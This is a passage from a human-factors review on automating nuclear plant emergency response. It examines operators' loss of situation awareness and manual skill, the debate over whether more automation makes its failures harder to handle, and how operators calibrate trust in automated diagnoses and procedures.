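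The shutdown figures are less reliable because one participant had 23 shutdowns in 29 faults, about half of all the shutdowns after faults in the experiment.

Le Blanc and colleagues conclude that more automation led to poorer situation awareness, but their scores barely support this. Scores for awareness of recent events differed by only 0.08 points between the manual and automatic conditions, and scores for awareness of the current state were lowest in manual control. They report averages without significance tests. Nearly everyone scored close to the maximum, partly because "nothing is out of range" was often the right answer, and it was right more often when the automation kept the process steady. The scored questions also did not cover what would happen next, which is a large part of what an operator needs to know at takeover. The experiment shows that people recovered worse from faults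 under automation, but not how much a loss of awareness contributed.

In the questionnaires, participants rated the automatic condition as the most variable of the four, which may partly explain why monitoring was difficult. They had learned to find steady pump speeds, but the automation repeatedly started and stopped the pumps and let the concentrations swing within the permitted range. A stopped pump could therefore be normal, so participants could not recognize a fault by comparing the automation's actions with how they would run the process themselves. Learned controllers in a nuclear plant could cause similar trouble because they may move valves in combinations that no operator would choose.

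None of the participants was a reactor crew, and researchers dispute whether the effect holds for experts.

### Losing the skill to take over

An operator may know exactly what is wrong and still handle it badly. Endsley's lecture slides from 2000 list loss of skills separately from loss of situation awareness, and the two problems need different remedies. To regain awareness, an operator needs current information about the plant, such as which pump failed ten minutes ago. Practice cannot provide this, but a good display can help restore awareness within minutes. Skills fade over months or years without use, and only practice restores them.

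According to Bainbridge, a formerly skilled operator who has spent years monitoring may control the plant like a beginner. Experienced process operators can move a plant to a new level smoothly with few adjustments, while inexperienced operators overshoot and correct, so the plant swings around the target. The loss of skill also makes diagnosis harder, because the operator cannot easily tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault or from a clumsy correction. The corrections also add to the workload.

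Operators' knowledge of the plant also fades when they rarely control it. People recall best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing the results. They retain little from classroom teaching without such practice. Bainbridge worried that early automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

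Nuclear plant operators set valves by experience, a skill they could lose if Lee's cooldown controller always did it for them. They would then have to get that experience elsewhere. Crews already practice accidents on simulators, since they can hardly do so on the plant. An autonomous system would add to this training, because crews would have to practice both the manual response and taking it over from a machine halfway through.

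Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or giving them simulator practice where that was not feasible. A very simple simulator can teach the basic behavior of a process, but operators need a high-fidelity one to learn fast and accurate reactions. Still pictures of the control panel are not enough to teach them to recognize a fault from the way readings change.

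With practice, the Idaho participants' average time out of range after a fault fell from 15.1 seconds on the first day to 8.1 on the fourth, even though they had all passed the competence test beforehand. These figures measure how much skill they gained, but not how fast it fades. The studies Bainbridge cites on manual control don't measure this either, because they compare experienced operators with inexperienced ones rather than following the same people through years of monitoring. The US Federal Aviation Administration nevertheless warned in a 2013 safety alert, quoted by O'Hara and Higgins, that continuous use of automatic flight systems could weaken pilots' ability to recover an aircraft quickly. It encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when workload was low.

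### Why emergencies are the worst case

Emergencies are rare, and better automation means operators have to intervene even less often. Endsley's *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) calls the result the "automation conundrum": as automation becomes more capable and reliable, operators become less aware of the situation and less likely to be able to take over when needed. Bainbridge had already concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because daily work gives their operators so little experience of intervening.

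When an operator has to take over from the automation, something has usually gone wrong, and ordinary actions may not work. Bainbridge argued that the operator then needs to be more skilled and less heavily loaded than average. But automation tends to produce an operator who is out of practice and must diagnose the fault while controlling the plant.

The speed of an accident makes this problem worse, though more in some phases than in others. Bainbridge named pressurized water reactors as a case where failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, because even an operator who had followed the process closely could not act in time. The automatic trip and safety injection provide that response. The later response is slower but still has deadlines. After a pipe break, for example, the storage tank that supplies the injection pumps lasts 30 to 45 minutes. If an operator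 needed the quarter to half an hour that Bainbridge mentions to get a feel for the process, much of that time would be gone before they could plan the switch to the sump with any confidence.

The 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 shows how quickly a crew can fail to work out what is happening after automation disconnects. O'Hara and Higgins recount that the airspeed sensors failed while the aircraft was cruising over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The failure took the pilots completely by surprise. They had trouble handling the aircraft at high altitude in turbulence, and the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up sharply. According to the official accident report, the crew probably never understood that they had lost only their airspeed information. Within about a minute, their attempts to understand the situation had failed and their cooperation was breaking down. All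 228 people on board died. The investigators cited both the crew's failure to regain situation awareness and concerns about manual flying skills. These problems are hard to separate in an accident like this, because poor handling changes the readings the crew is trying to interpret.

Simulators can prepare crews for rare events only if someone has anticipated them. Bainbridge therefore recommended teaching general strategies rather than fixed responses. She noted that procedures cannot cover every possibility either, and found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then keep them in the system to provide intelligence. Nuclear plants partly address this problem with symptom-based procedures, which do not depend on a diagnosis. But a crew that takes over from an autonomous system must also find out what the system has done and is still doing before the crew can safely act.

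## Whether more automation makes its failures harder to handle

In the second Idaho experiment, automation kept the simulated plant steadier in normal operation but left people slower to recover from faults. Christopher Wickens and other researchers call this pattern the "lumberjack effect", because a taller tree falls harder. They claim that with more automation, people and automation together perform routine tasks better, and people have less work to do. They also claim that when the automation fails, people perform worse and are less aware of what is going on than they would have been with less automation.

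An autonomous emergency system would be near the top of this scale. If the claim holds for reactor crews, such a system would help them most when it worked but also leave them least prepared to handle its failure. But most of the supporting experiments used students, and two researchers who tested the claim with licensed operators say it does not hold for that group.

### The experiments behind the claim

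In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for degree of automation), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the claim that more automation makes its failures harder to handle. They rely mainly on a meta-analysis that Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two others published in 2014. It combined 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. The tasks included air traffic control, supervising uncrewed aircraft, and finding faults in a simulated process.

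Few of the experiments reported how large their effects were, so the researchers worked with rankings. They ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and again by result, and treated two results as tied unless the difference was statistically significant. They then calculated a rank correlation called Kendall's tau. The version that allows for ties is

τ = (C − D) / √(P × Q)

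Here C is the number of pairs of conditions in which the more automated one has the higher result, and D is the number in which it has the lower result. P is the number of pairs that differ in automation, and Q is the number that differ in result. Suppose an experiment has three conditions, and performance improves significantly with each increase in automation. The more automated condition then has the higher result in all three pairs, so τ is 1. If performance is significantly better only in the most automated condition, two pairs follow this pattern and one is tied, so τ is 2/√(3 × 2), or 0.82. This measure reflects how consistently results follow automation, but its value is the same for large and small improvements.

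| Measure | Experiments | Average τ | p (one-tailed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 | 0.0005 |
| Performance after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 | 0.03 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.05 |
| Workload as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 | about 0.11 |

The benefit in routine work is well supported, but the other results are weaker. The published table gives p = 0.056 for workload, but the t value in the same table, −1.28 for 12 experiments, corresponds to about 0.11. The tests were also one-tailed, meaning they tested for an effect only in the predicted direction. Two-tailed tests would double the p-values, and neither the drop in performance after a failure nor the loss of awareness would then be significant at the usual 5% level. Results also varied between experiments. With more automation, awareness fell in five, did not change significantly in four, and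 rose in two.

The researchers found a much sharper trade-off in experiments that crossed the boundary between automation that helps people assess a situation and automation that helps choose or carry out an action. In this group, τ for performance after a failure was −0.90. This result is the most relevant to an autonomous emergency system, which crosses that boundary by definition. However, the values listed for each experiment indicate that only two of the six experiments in the group measured performance after a failure, and both came from the research group of Onnasch and her co-author Dietrich Manzey. Two experiments from one laboratory are not enough to establish the boundary, though it may well be real.

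### A test with licensed operators

Greg Jamieson, an engineer at the University of Toronto, and Gyrd Skraaning, of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, doubt that these results apply to real control rooms. They point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 experiments used participants other than students. In one of the four, military personnel did a task outside their expertise. Only one of the four measured performance after the automation failed, and the degree of automation had no significant effect on its participants, who were air traffic controllers.

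In a paper first published online in 2019, Jamieson and Skraaning reported their own test from the Halden Reactor Project, an international research program in Norway. Eight crews of three licensed operators worked in a full-scope nuclear simulator, using four versions of a computerized procedure system, one manual and three with increasing levels of automation.

Every scenario had three phases. First, the crew spent about half an hour testing the plant's pressure relief system by opening and closing 16 pilot valves. One pilot valve failed and left its relief valve stuck open, which the crew could correct by closing a separate block valve. Next, a disturbance brought the relief system into use, so the stuck valve could drain coolant and cool the plant too fast. Finally, the reactor tripped and the relief system opened again. The crews went through four variants, each with a different stuck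 valve and disturbance. The researchers randomly assigned the variants to the four versions of the procedure system.

The degree of automation did not significantly affect how fast the crews responded, how well they performed or how much workload they reported. Their awareness scores rose with more automation, the opposite of the prediction. The only result that fitted the lumberjack claim was that operators reported more out-of-the-loop difficulty when the procedures were more automated.

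The data are probably much older than the paper. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, a set of slides from 2018, describe an experiment from 2002 with the same kind of procedure system, the same awareness measure and the same size of effect on awareness. The slides also cover three other experiments:

- **1998:** Three specialists sorted six realistic scenarios by how automated they were. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to confirm this by counting the automatic actions in each scenario and how long they lasted. Depending on the formula, they could justify almost any classification.
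- **2002, in France:** Automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on awareness, workload or performance after a failure. The statistics imply only six participants. One slide describes them as mostly engineers, while another lists licensed operators.
- **2009:** Automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to 50% power, and operators helped when systems failed. Specialists sorted the data into 127 cases in which operators were in the loop and 17 in which they probably weren't. When they examined the 17, they did not find the expected decline in performance.

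These experiments are weak evidence against the claim. Six people are too few to rule out an effect, and the 2009 search for out-of-the-loop events covered only highly automated operation, so it had no comparison. The 1998 result raises a different problem, because a prediction about "more automation" is hard to apply if specialists can't agree on which situation has more, and in a real plant dozens of automatic devices start and stop as the situation changes.

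### The objections to the test

Wickens and colleagues raised five objections in 2020. One is that Jamieson and Skraaning's experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine work and failures. That's true, but Jamieson and Skraaning were challenging the claim that more automation makes failures harder to handle, not the better-supported claim that it improves routine performance.

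Another objection is that eight crews may be too few to reveal a real difference. Jamieson and Skraaning responded by adding data from two more scenarios in the same series. The effects on response time and task performance were still far from significant (p = 0.78 and p = 0.70). They put the power of this analysis at 94%, so it would probably have detected an effect of the size they assumed but could have missed a smaller one.

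Mica Endsley, whose work on situation awareness appears in the previous section, added that the crews met a stuck valve in every scenario, so it would hardly have surprised them after the first. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that closing the block valve was far from obvious. Some crews found this solution, while others never solved the scenario. Their reply shows that the task stayed difficult, but it doesn't show that the fault stayed unexpected. Unexpected failures matter most when operators have to take over.

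Wickens and colleagues also objected that Jamieson and Skraaning had discounted the operators' own ratings. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the operators may simply have been unfamiliar with the new automation or disliked it. The ratings show that experienced crews found the automation harder to work with, but not whether their performance suffered. A designer would still want to know why the crews found it harder.

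The objection to the awareness measure is stronger. After each scenario, the operators rated how important eight plant parameters had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with experts' ratings. Wickens and colleagues argued that an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. Endsley noted that a questionnaire at the end also gives operators the benefit of hindsight. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the usual method, freezing the simulator to ask questions, can disrupt the work, and that no awareness measure has been adequately validated in process control. They also pointed out that the meta-analysis had treated some kinds of error as signs of lost awareness, a measure no more direct than their questionnaire. Even so, their result is not good evidence that automation improved the crews' knowledge of the plant's current state.

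### What counts as a failure

The most important objection is that the failure was in a plant valve rather than in the procedure system, which kept working. Wickens and colleagues argue that a working system that helps people manage faults might well improve their performance. In a proper test, the procedure system itself would suddenly become unavailable, recommend a wrong step or fail to report a critical condition.

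Jamieson and Skraaning answered that the automation had stopped, because the valve stayed open and so the conditions for the next step were not met. Endsley, who supported the other four objections, agreed with them on this point and called the situation representative of many automation failures. But in 2018 Jamieson and Skraaning had listed what appears to be the same result under routine performance, and in the later paper they treated it as performance after a failure.

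In 2023 and 2024 the debate expanded to include the kinds of failure that researchers study. Jamieson and Skraaning wrote that experimenters mostly simulate a sudden, unexplained loss of an automatic function, whereas accidents often develop differently. The automation may work as designed in conditions its designers never planned for, act on a faulty sensor, or compensate for a broken component until it no longer can. Their best argument is that results from one kind of failure may not apply to the others. A review of driving experiments supports their complaint that research neglects these broader, systemic failures, since it found only two experiments that included one.

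Endsley's best argument is that nobody has shown that people respond differently to these kinds of failure. She also classed 58% of the cases in a published list of 26 aircraft accidents and incidents as involving out-of-the-loop or awareness problems. These were experienced pilots in real aircraft, so the problem isn't confined to students in laboratories. She considers the lumberjack effect a matter of probability, which a few experiments without it do not refute. Factors such as competing tasks and clear displays make it stronger or weaker.

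Jamieson and Skraaning countered that the original model made a general prediction without those factors, and that its defenders should revise it if they need the factors to explain a null result. That is a fair demand, although a revised model would still give designers reason to guard against the same danger. Neither the accident list nor Billings's earlier review of accidents can show how often automation causes trouble.

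The broader definition is more useful for an autonomous emergency system. Such a system could stop because a valve is stuck, and the Halden experiment suggests crews may handle that about equally well at different degrees of automation. It could also misdiagnose the accident and carry on without any sign of trouble. The Halden crews did not face that kind of failure, so their results can't show how well a crew would notice it.

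### Results from emergency procedures and rail signaling

Qing, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of Automation for Emergency Operating Procedures on Human Performance*, studied a task close to the one an autonomous system would take over. Twenty students of nuclear engineering and related subjects, who had no operating experience and received three hours of training, handled a simulated steam generator tube rupture once with each of three kinds of procedure. One was on paper, one showed the same pages on a screen with links between them, and the third also displayed the readings and equipment relevant to each step. During each run, the experimenter froze the screens once and asked about the plant.

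With the most automated procedures, the students scored 21.9 points higher on performance than with paper and reported a lower workload. But their awareness score was 0.165 lower, apparently on a scale from 0 to 1. They noticed less of what was happening and were worse at predicting what would happen next, though their understanding of the situation did not differ significantly. Qing and colleagues think the students relaxed and relied on the procedure screen, so they paid less attention to the other three screens. Of the separate parts of the workload score, only physical demand fell significantly, which makes it less likely that awareness fell because the task had become mentally too easy.

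This supports part of the lumberjack claim. The automation never failed, so the experiment can't show whether lower awareness would have slowed a takeover. It suggests that awareness can fall even when the automation doesn't choose actions, because the most automated procedures only collected and displayed information. If the students missed what was on the other screens, a better layout might restore some of their awareness without changing the degree of automation.

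The experiment by Balfe, Sharples and Wilson in *Impact of Automation* had fewer participants, but they were experts using automation they knew from work. The six signallers, who route trains, each had at least five years of experience at a large London signal box. They worked on a training simulator with manual routing, with preset routes, and with a system that chose routes from the timetable and resolved conflicts between trains. After 15 minutes of normal traffic, the researchers closed a busy station platform, and the signallers had to route trains around it for another 15 minutes.

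| | Manual | Preset routes | Automatic route choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance over the whole run | 75% | 82% | 85% |
| Workload before the closure (scale of 1 to 9) | 4.40 | 3.31 | 1.77 |
| Workload after the closure | 5.52 | 4.37 | 3.69 |

Workload rose most steeply with the most automation, from 1.77 to 3.69, but was still lower than manual signallers had reported in normal traffic. A steep rise may be a problem if it catches someone unprepared, and the signallers had spent much longer sitting back and watching than under manual control. Even so, there was no sign in the experiment that the closure overloaded them.

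The most automated condition also had the best performance, but the simulator scored each run as a whole, so a good first half could have hidden a worse second half. Balfe and colleagues did not measure awareness because they had no validated measure of it for signalling. They also told the signallers when the platform closed, whereas a crew taking over from an autonomous system might first have to discover that something was wrong.

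### Students, former operators and working crews

Experimenters use students because operators are scarce and expensive to bring in. The NRC has studied how well students can substitute for operators in experiments at its Human Performance Test Facility, which it runs with the University of Central Florida. Lin, Matthews and colleagues (2022), in *Novices as Models of Expert Operators*, compared 71 students with 18 expert operators on the same digital simulator. A third group of 30 experts used an older analog design. Watkins, Grasso and colleagues, in *Effects of Automation Level and Task Demands on Workload, Performance, and Trust*, describe the experts in this research as former operators.

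The students and the experts used the same simulator to check readings, watch for changes and operate controls. They gave similar ratings of overall workload, and their heart and brain measurements showed no significant differences, though the experts reported lower demand on a few specific mental resources. Some of the similarity was intentional, because the researchers had simplified the panels and procedures so that novices would experience a workload comparable to that of experts on the real job. With only 18 experts, the study could also have missed a moderate difference.

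Students can stand in for operators in studies of how demanding a task is, but Watkins and colleagues limit the comparison to tasks that depend on practiced skills or fixed rules. Diagnosing an accident after automation fails depends instead on knowledge of the plant that a few hours of training can't provide. Using students to study it could bias the results in either direction. Experts may recover better because they know what should be happening, or their performance may drop more because automation takes over work they were good at.

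More automation doesn't always reduce workload. In one of two experiments that Watkins and colleagues published in September 2025 in the NRC's *Research Information Letters* series, participants acted as reactor operators in simulated emergencies, with automation that worked either by consent or by exception. They responded faster with operation by exception in some tasks, but did not consistently report less workload. In the simpler tasks they sometimes reported more, especially from time pressure. In a separate reanalysis of student and expert data, the NRC found that both groups rated their workload lower than the physiological measures suggested. A control room trial that relies only on questionnaires could therefore underestimate operators' workload.

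### What a designer can conclude for now

Designers can't rely on a general rule to choose the right degree of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration on airlines that had written policies around fixed levels of automation. Several airlines found that pilots combine autopilot functions in ways that don't fit a single scale, and changed their policies to let pilots choose the combination. The results of the meta-analysis suggest that each increase in automation brings some benefit and some risk, so they don't support a universal middle level either.

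The choice depends on how often the automation fails and how much harm the extra difficulty does. Suppose that more automation brings a benefit b in each routine event and an additional loss c in each failure, and that a share p of all events are failures. More automation then pays on average if

(1 − p) × b > p × c

In the Idaho experiment, full automation reduced time out of range by 7.0 seconds after a change in production and increased it by 10.9 seconds after a fault. It would therefore reduce total time out of range as long as fewer than 39% of events were faults. But a second out of range can matter far more during a fault. If it mattered a hundred times as much, full automation would be worthwhile only if fewer than about 0.6% of events were faults. Jamieson and Skraaning's results suggest that the loss of performance when automation fails may be close to zero for crews facing some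 failures, while Wickens and colleagues expect it to grow with the degree of automation. Even a small loss could have serious consequences in a nuclear emergency, so a designer shouldn't assume there is none because eight crews showed no significant difference.

The meta-analysis suggests that people who may have to take over should stay involved in choosing and carrying out actions. An autonomous emergency system gives up much of that protection to gain speed and consistency, although a design could return some of the work to the crew during operation. Its designers therefore need to test how crews cope when that particular system fails. Trials should include a plausible but wrong diagnosis as well as a failure in which the system clearly stops, because a crew that handles the stop well may still follow the wrong diagnosis.

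## How operators come to trust automation too much or too little

A crew that trusts an automated system is more likely to follow its wrong diagnoses. The right level of trust depends on the system's reliability, which the crew can only estimate. O'Hara and Higgins plot operators' trust against the automation's reliability. Trust is calibrated on the diagonal, where it matches reliability. Above the diagonal, operators trust the automation more than it deserves and keep using it when they should stop, which is misuse. Below the diagonal, they trust it too little and reject automation that would help them, which is disuse.

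A second diagram shows what happens as automation becomes less reliable. Operators notice the decline, though they may misjudge its size, and spend more effort checking the automation and less on the task. Performance falls until they stop using the automation and work by hand, then recovers a little because they can concentrate on the task again. Neither diagram has numbers on its axes, so they describe a pattern but can't predict when a given crew will switch to manual control.

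The more harm a mistake would do, the more reliable automation must be before an operator should rely on it. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which participants searched simulated buildings for gunmen, and a robot advised them which armor to wear. A search took 7 seconds in heavy armor and 3 seconds in light armor, but anyone who met gunmen in light armor lost another 20 seconds. Light armor therefore saved time on average only if the chance of meeting gunmen was below 4/20, or 20%. With a penalty of 200 seconds, the threshold would have been 2%. In a nuclear emergency, a wrong action can do far more harm than the delay from checking it, so an operator may be right to check a system that is correct 99 times out of 100.

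### How trust falls and recovers

The classic experiments on trust in process control used a simulated pasteurization plant, in which participants could leave equipment on automatic or control it by hand. Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray reported two of them in *Trust in Automation, Part II* (1996). They made parts of the automation perform badly, asked participants how much they trusted it, and recorded how much participants used and monitored it.

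Trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence reduced it, even one that had no effect on the plant's overall performance. Distrust of one function spread to another function of the same component, but not to a separate component. Participants used automation they trusted and monitored it less, but took over when they distrusted it.

That last result makes misuse hard to correct, because people who check less find fewer of the faults that would lower their trust. In an autonomous emergency system, distrust could cause the opposite problem if it spreads from one function to another. A crew that sees the system as one machine might doubt a correct diagnosis because of a clumsy but harmless valve movement.

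John Lee (not the Chosun researcher) and Moray tracked trust over time in *Trust, Control Strategies and Allocation of Function in Human-Machine Systems* (1992). Trust fell after faults and recovered gradually over later runs. Their model predicts trust from its previous level and from recent faults and performance. An operator's trust can therefore lag behind the automation's actual condition after a failure or a repair.

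In *Trust, Self-Confidence, and Operators' Adaptation to Automation* (1994), Lee and Moray also asked participants how confident they were in their own manual control. In general, participants chose automatic control when their trust exceeded their self-confidence, and manual control when it did not. The model can be written as

A(t) = φ × A(t−1) + a × [T(t) − S(t)] + b × B + e(t)

A(t) is how much a participant used automatic control in run t, T is trust, and S is self-confidence. B is the participant's bias toward one kind of control, e is random variation, and φ, a and b are constants estimated from the data. The model accounted for 61% to 87% of the variation in the use of the plant's three automatic controllers. Part of that fit comes from the first term, since people tend to use automatic control about as much as they did in the previous run.

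Suppose an operator rates trust in a cooldown controller at 7 out of 10 and confidence in cooling the plant by hand at 8. Self-confidence is higher than trust, which favors manual control. After several years without practice, self-confidence drops to 5 while trust stays at 7, so the operator leaves the controller on, although it is no more reliable than before. Loss of skill can therefore lead to misuse even if trust doesn't change. Manual practice could counteract this, but only if it gives operators an accurate idea of their own ability.

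These participants were not plant operators, and they could switch between manual and automatic control as often as they liked. They also saw many more faults than a reactor crew would. Watkins and colleagues note that much of the research on trust concerns automation of moderate or even low reliability, which nuclear plants are unlikely to have.

### Why a good record proves little

A controller in a pasteurization experiment could work or fail many times in front of the same person. An autonomous emergency system acts only in an emergency, so a crew might see it handle few real accidents, or none. Suppose the system fails on a share p of the occasions when the plant needs it, called demands, and that each demand is independent of the others. The chance of n successes in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that reduces this chance to 5%:

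p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Demands without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Operators can't easily tell a good system from a bad one after ten successes in a row. A system that fails once in a hundred demands has a 90% chance of succeeding ten times in a row, and one that fails once in ten still has a 35% chance. A crew that had seen only those ten successes would probably come to trust either system.

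Even these bounds hold only if the demands are alike. A system's response to ten small leaks is weak evidence of how it would handle a ruptured steam generator tube, and a design error could make it fail on every tube rupture. Evidence about reliability therefore has to come mostly from simulation, where designers can run thousands of accidents, and from what the interface shows about the accident in progress. Simulated accidents are useful evidence only to the extent that the simulator behaves like the plant. Operators will not have watched most of the simulations, so they have to rely on someone else's account of the results.

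### Trust in an automated emergency procedure

Schreck and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant Operation*, measured workload and trust at two levels of automation. This appears to be the experiment by Watkins and colleagues described in the previous section, because the two publications report the same workload scores.

The participants were 45 students with no experience of operating a nuclear plant. Each worked through an emergency procedure for a total loss of alternating-current power twice, once with operation by consent and once with operation by exception. The student checked the state of an instrument or control in 17 of the procedure's 25 steps, watched an instrument for a change in four, and operated a control in four.

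The automation supported every step. Under operation by exception, students had a set time to override its result before it went ahead. The automation gave a wrong result on two of the checks, so it was right on 92% of the steps. The researchers had told the students that it was highly reliable but not perfect. The students also had to watch 12 gauges and tap any that fell below 20%.

| Average result | By consent | By exception |
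|---|---|---|
| Overall workload (0 to 100) | 22.2 | 25.4 |
| Time pressure (0 to 100) | 19.1 | 28.1 |
| Response time over all tasks | 8.8 s | 7.3 s |
| Response time to a falling gauge | 12.5 s | 10.1 s |
| Accuracy on the gauges | 59% | 65% |

The extra time pressure with operation by exception may come from having to keep track of the time left to override. The differences in overall workload and gauge accuracy were not significant. The two publications disagree about gauge response times. Schreck and colleagues list the difference as significant, but Watkins and colleagues report no significant effect.

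After each run, the students filled in a trust questionnaire with 12 statements, such as "The system is dependable" and "I am wary of the system." On a scale from 12 to 84, average scores were in the mid-50s at both levels of automation and did not differ significantly. Students who had said beforehand that they were willing to rely on automation tended to trust this system more, but this general attitude accounted for only 14% to 18% of the variation in trust (correlations of 0.37 and 0.43).

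Watkins and colleagues conclude that the students trusted the automation too little for its reliability. The data don't establish this, because no score on the questionnaire corresponds to the automation being right 92% of the time. An error in one step out of twelve is also a lot for an emergency procedure, so some wariness was justified. Whether the students caught the two wrong checks would have been better evidence of whether their trust was calibrated, but the researchers measured performance on the procedure steps only by response time.

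A follow-up experiment by Watkins and colleagues did measure accuracy. Its 31 students worked with operation by consent, and the automation was wrong on six of 45 steps. The students got 94% of their 17 checks right, which means they got about one wrong. The automation had misjudged two of the 17. If all the students' errors came from accepting the automation's mistakes, they missed almost half of those mistakes. High overall accuracy can therefore hide misuse when the automation is mostly correct.

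The same experiment can't show whether failures reduce trust. Trust did not differ between its two conditions, but the automation failed equally often in both. Its measure of dependence on automation is also flawed for checks, because Watkins and colleagues counted a student who correctly rejected a wrong result as depending on the automation, so the 94% "dependence" figure measures accuracy.

Students depended on the automation only 47% of the time on steps that required watching an instrument. But the automation did not report until the five-minute watch was over, and students who responded on the panel themselves did not count as depending on it. Some of them may have seen the change before the automation reported it.

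Watkins and colleagues also suggest that training could target operators with particular attitudes to automation. The evidence for this is thin. One table reports 180 correlations between three measures of attitude and 30 measures of accuracy under two conditions. Nineteen are significant, but chance alone would produce about nine, and many of the measures overlap.

### When a procedure misjudges the plant

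*Envisioning Human-Automation Interactions for Responding Emergency Situations of NPPs* (Kim and Park, 2018) describes an experiment in which a computerized procedure wrongly indicated that the plant met one of the procedure's conditions. The operators failed to identify the error.

Kim and Park cite a 2017 report from the Halden Reactor Project. Taylor, Hildebrandt and colleagues wrote that report and also published a conference paper with almost the same title, *Operator Response to Failure of a Computerized Procedure System* (2018). The paper describes a 2016 pilot study at a training simulator, apparently the same experiment. The study covered failures of the automatic evaluation of steps, of the function that keeps the crew's place in the procedure, and of the whole system. It was meant to explore how operators respond and to find topics for later research, so the results are a warning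 that operators can miss a false evaluation, but they don't measure how often this happens.

The crew can see when a whole procedure system stops working, but a false "condition met" looks exactly like a true one. The crew can detect the error only by comparing the result with the plant, which repeats some of the work the automation was supposed to save. Checking every step would remove much of the automation's benefit, but the crew can't skip the checks entirely without leaving every error in place.

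An operator needs only seconds to confirm the two conditions for stopping the reactor coolant pumps in Kang and Lee's example. A diagnosis that a neural network has made from many readings over several minutes is much harder to confirm, yet an error in it could affect every later step.

### What explanations do to reliance

Designers often propose transparency as a remedy for both misuse and disuse. In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, transparency means that operators can observe the automation's goals, activities or effects directly in the human-system interface. The expected benefits of transparency include more effective reliance on the automation and more appropriate trust in it. An explanation is a narrower form of transparency that gives the reasons for a particular result, such as the readings that contributed most to a diagnosis.

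Transparency is different from trustworthiness, which is whether the automation deserves to be trusted. A new display can raise trust without making the system more trustworthy. Akash and colleagues cite several studies in which people had greater trust in more transparent systems, but that is an improvement only if people trusted the system too little before. They also cite researchers who argue that information can lower trust if people can't interpret it or act on it. More detail takes longer to read and can distract people from what matters. The evidence is mixed on whether transparency always increases workload.

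One experiment in a nuclear control room shows why designers should not judge a display by trust alone. Watkins and colleagues report that Skraaning, Eitrheim and Lau (2010) compared transparent and non-transparent interfaces to automation. The transparent interface improved operators' situation awareness and increased their trust. It did not improve performance overall, and it made operators worse at detecting disturbances. They may have been too busy following the automation to watch the plant as well.

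Explanations of AI advice can increase reliance on wrong answers. Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), using tasks such as judging whether a review was positive and answering questions from a law school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as the participants, and its advice improved their results. Adding explanations did not improve the results further, but it made people more likely to accept the advice whether or not it was correct. AI has become far more capable since then, but that does not remove the problem, since a better system may also give more convincing reasons for its remaining errors.

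The same thing could happen with an accident diagnosis. Suppose a faulty sensor gives a low reading for primary circuit pressure, and a neural network diagnoses a pipe break. The explanation might highlight the low pressure. This would accurately describe how the network reached its diagnosis, but it would also make the diagnosis more convincing without giving the crew any reason to doubt the sensor. To reveal the mistake, the explanation would have to point to evidence against a break, such as normal containment pressure when a large break should have raised it.

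Akash and colleagues propose a system that adjusts its transparency, meaning how much information it displays, to the person during the task. It estimates trust from whether people accept its recommendations and workload from how quickly they respond. They report that this can improve the joint performance of people and automation compared with a fixed display. The method would be hard to transfer to a control room. An operator may accept a recommendation because it is correct, so acceptance is weak evidence of trust. A display that removed information to reduce trust could also remove what the crew needed to find a fault.

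### Whether displaying reliability helps

If operators can't learn a system's reliability from experience, designers can display it, but a crew can't tell from an overall figure whether to accept a particular diagnosis. John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter compared overall and case-by-case information in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information* (2006). Two groups of 15 instructor pilots each flew 28 simulated approaches with a neural-network aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. One group knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other also saw continual updates of the aid's confidence level.

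The pilots with updated information had fewer stalls caused by icing and were more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work. This is good evidence that a confidence display can help experienced people use automation, at least when they soon see the results of their actions. A crew cooling a reactor might wait much longer to find out that its first response was wrong.

Better-calibrated trust does not always lead to better decisions. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2020), Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy found that confidence scores helped people calibrate their trust in an AI model, but that this alone did not improve the decisions they made with it. People may also need knowledge that the AI lacks, because otherwise they have no better answer when its confidence is low. Reactor operators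 sometimes have such knowledge, for example about maintenance work in progress. But if neither the crew nor the system can identify an accident, the crew might learn from a low score only that it needs to fall back on the critical safety functions.

Displaying a system's reliability also requires a meaningful number. O'Hara and Higgins point out that this is easy for a simple, well-defined task, where reliability is the probability that the system does the task correctly. An alarm system needs two numbers, one for missed alarms and one for false alarms. Reliability is harder to define for systems that support complex tasks, and it may vary with the situation or the mode of operation.

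A single figure for how accurately a system diagnoses accidents can be misleading, because it depends on the mix of accidents tested. Suppose designers test a system on 900 simulated pipe breaks and 100 tube ruptures, and it identifies all the breaks and 90 of the ruptures. Its overall accuracy is 99%, but its accuracy for tube ruptures is only 90%. If half the accidents at a real plant were tube ruptures, its overall accuracy there would be 95%.

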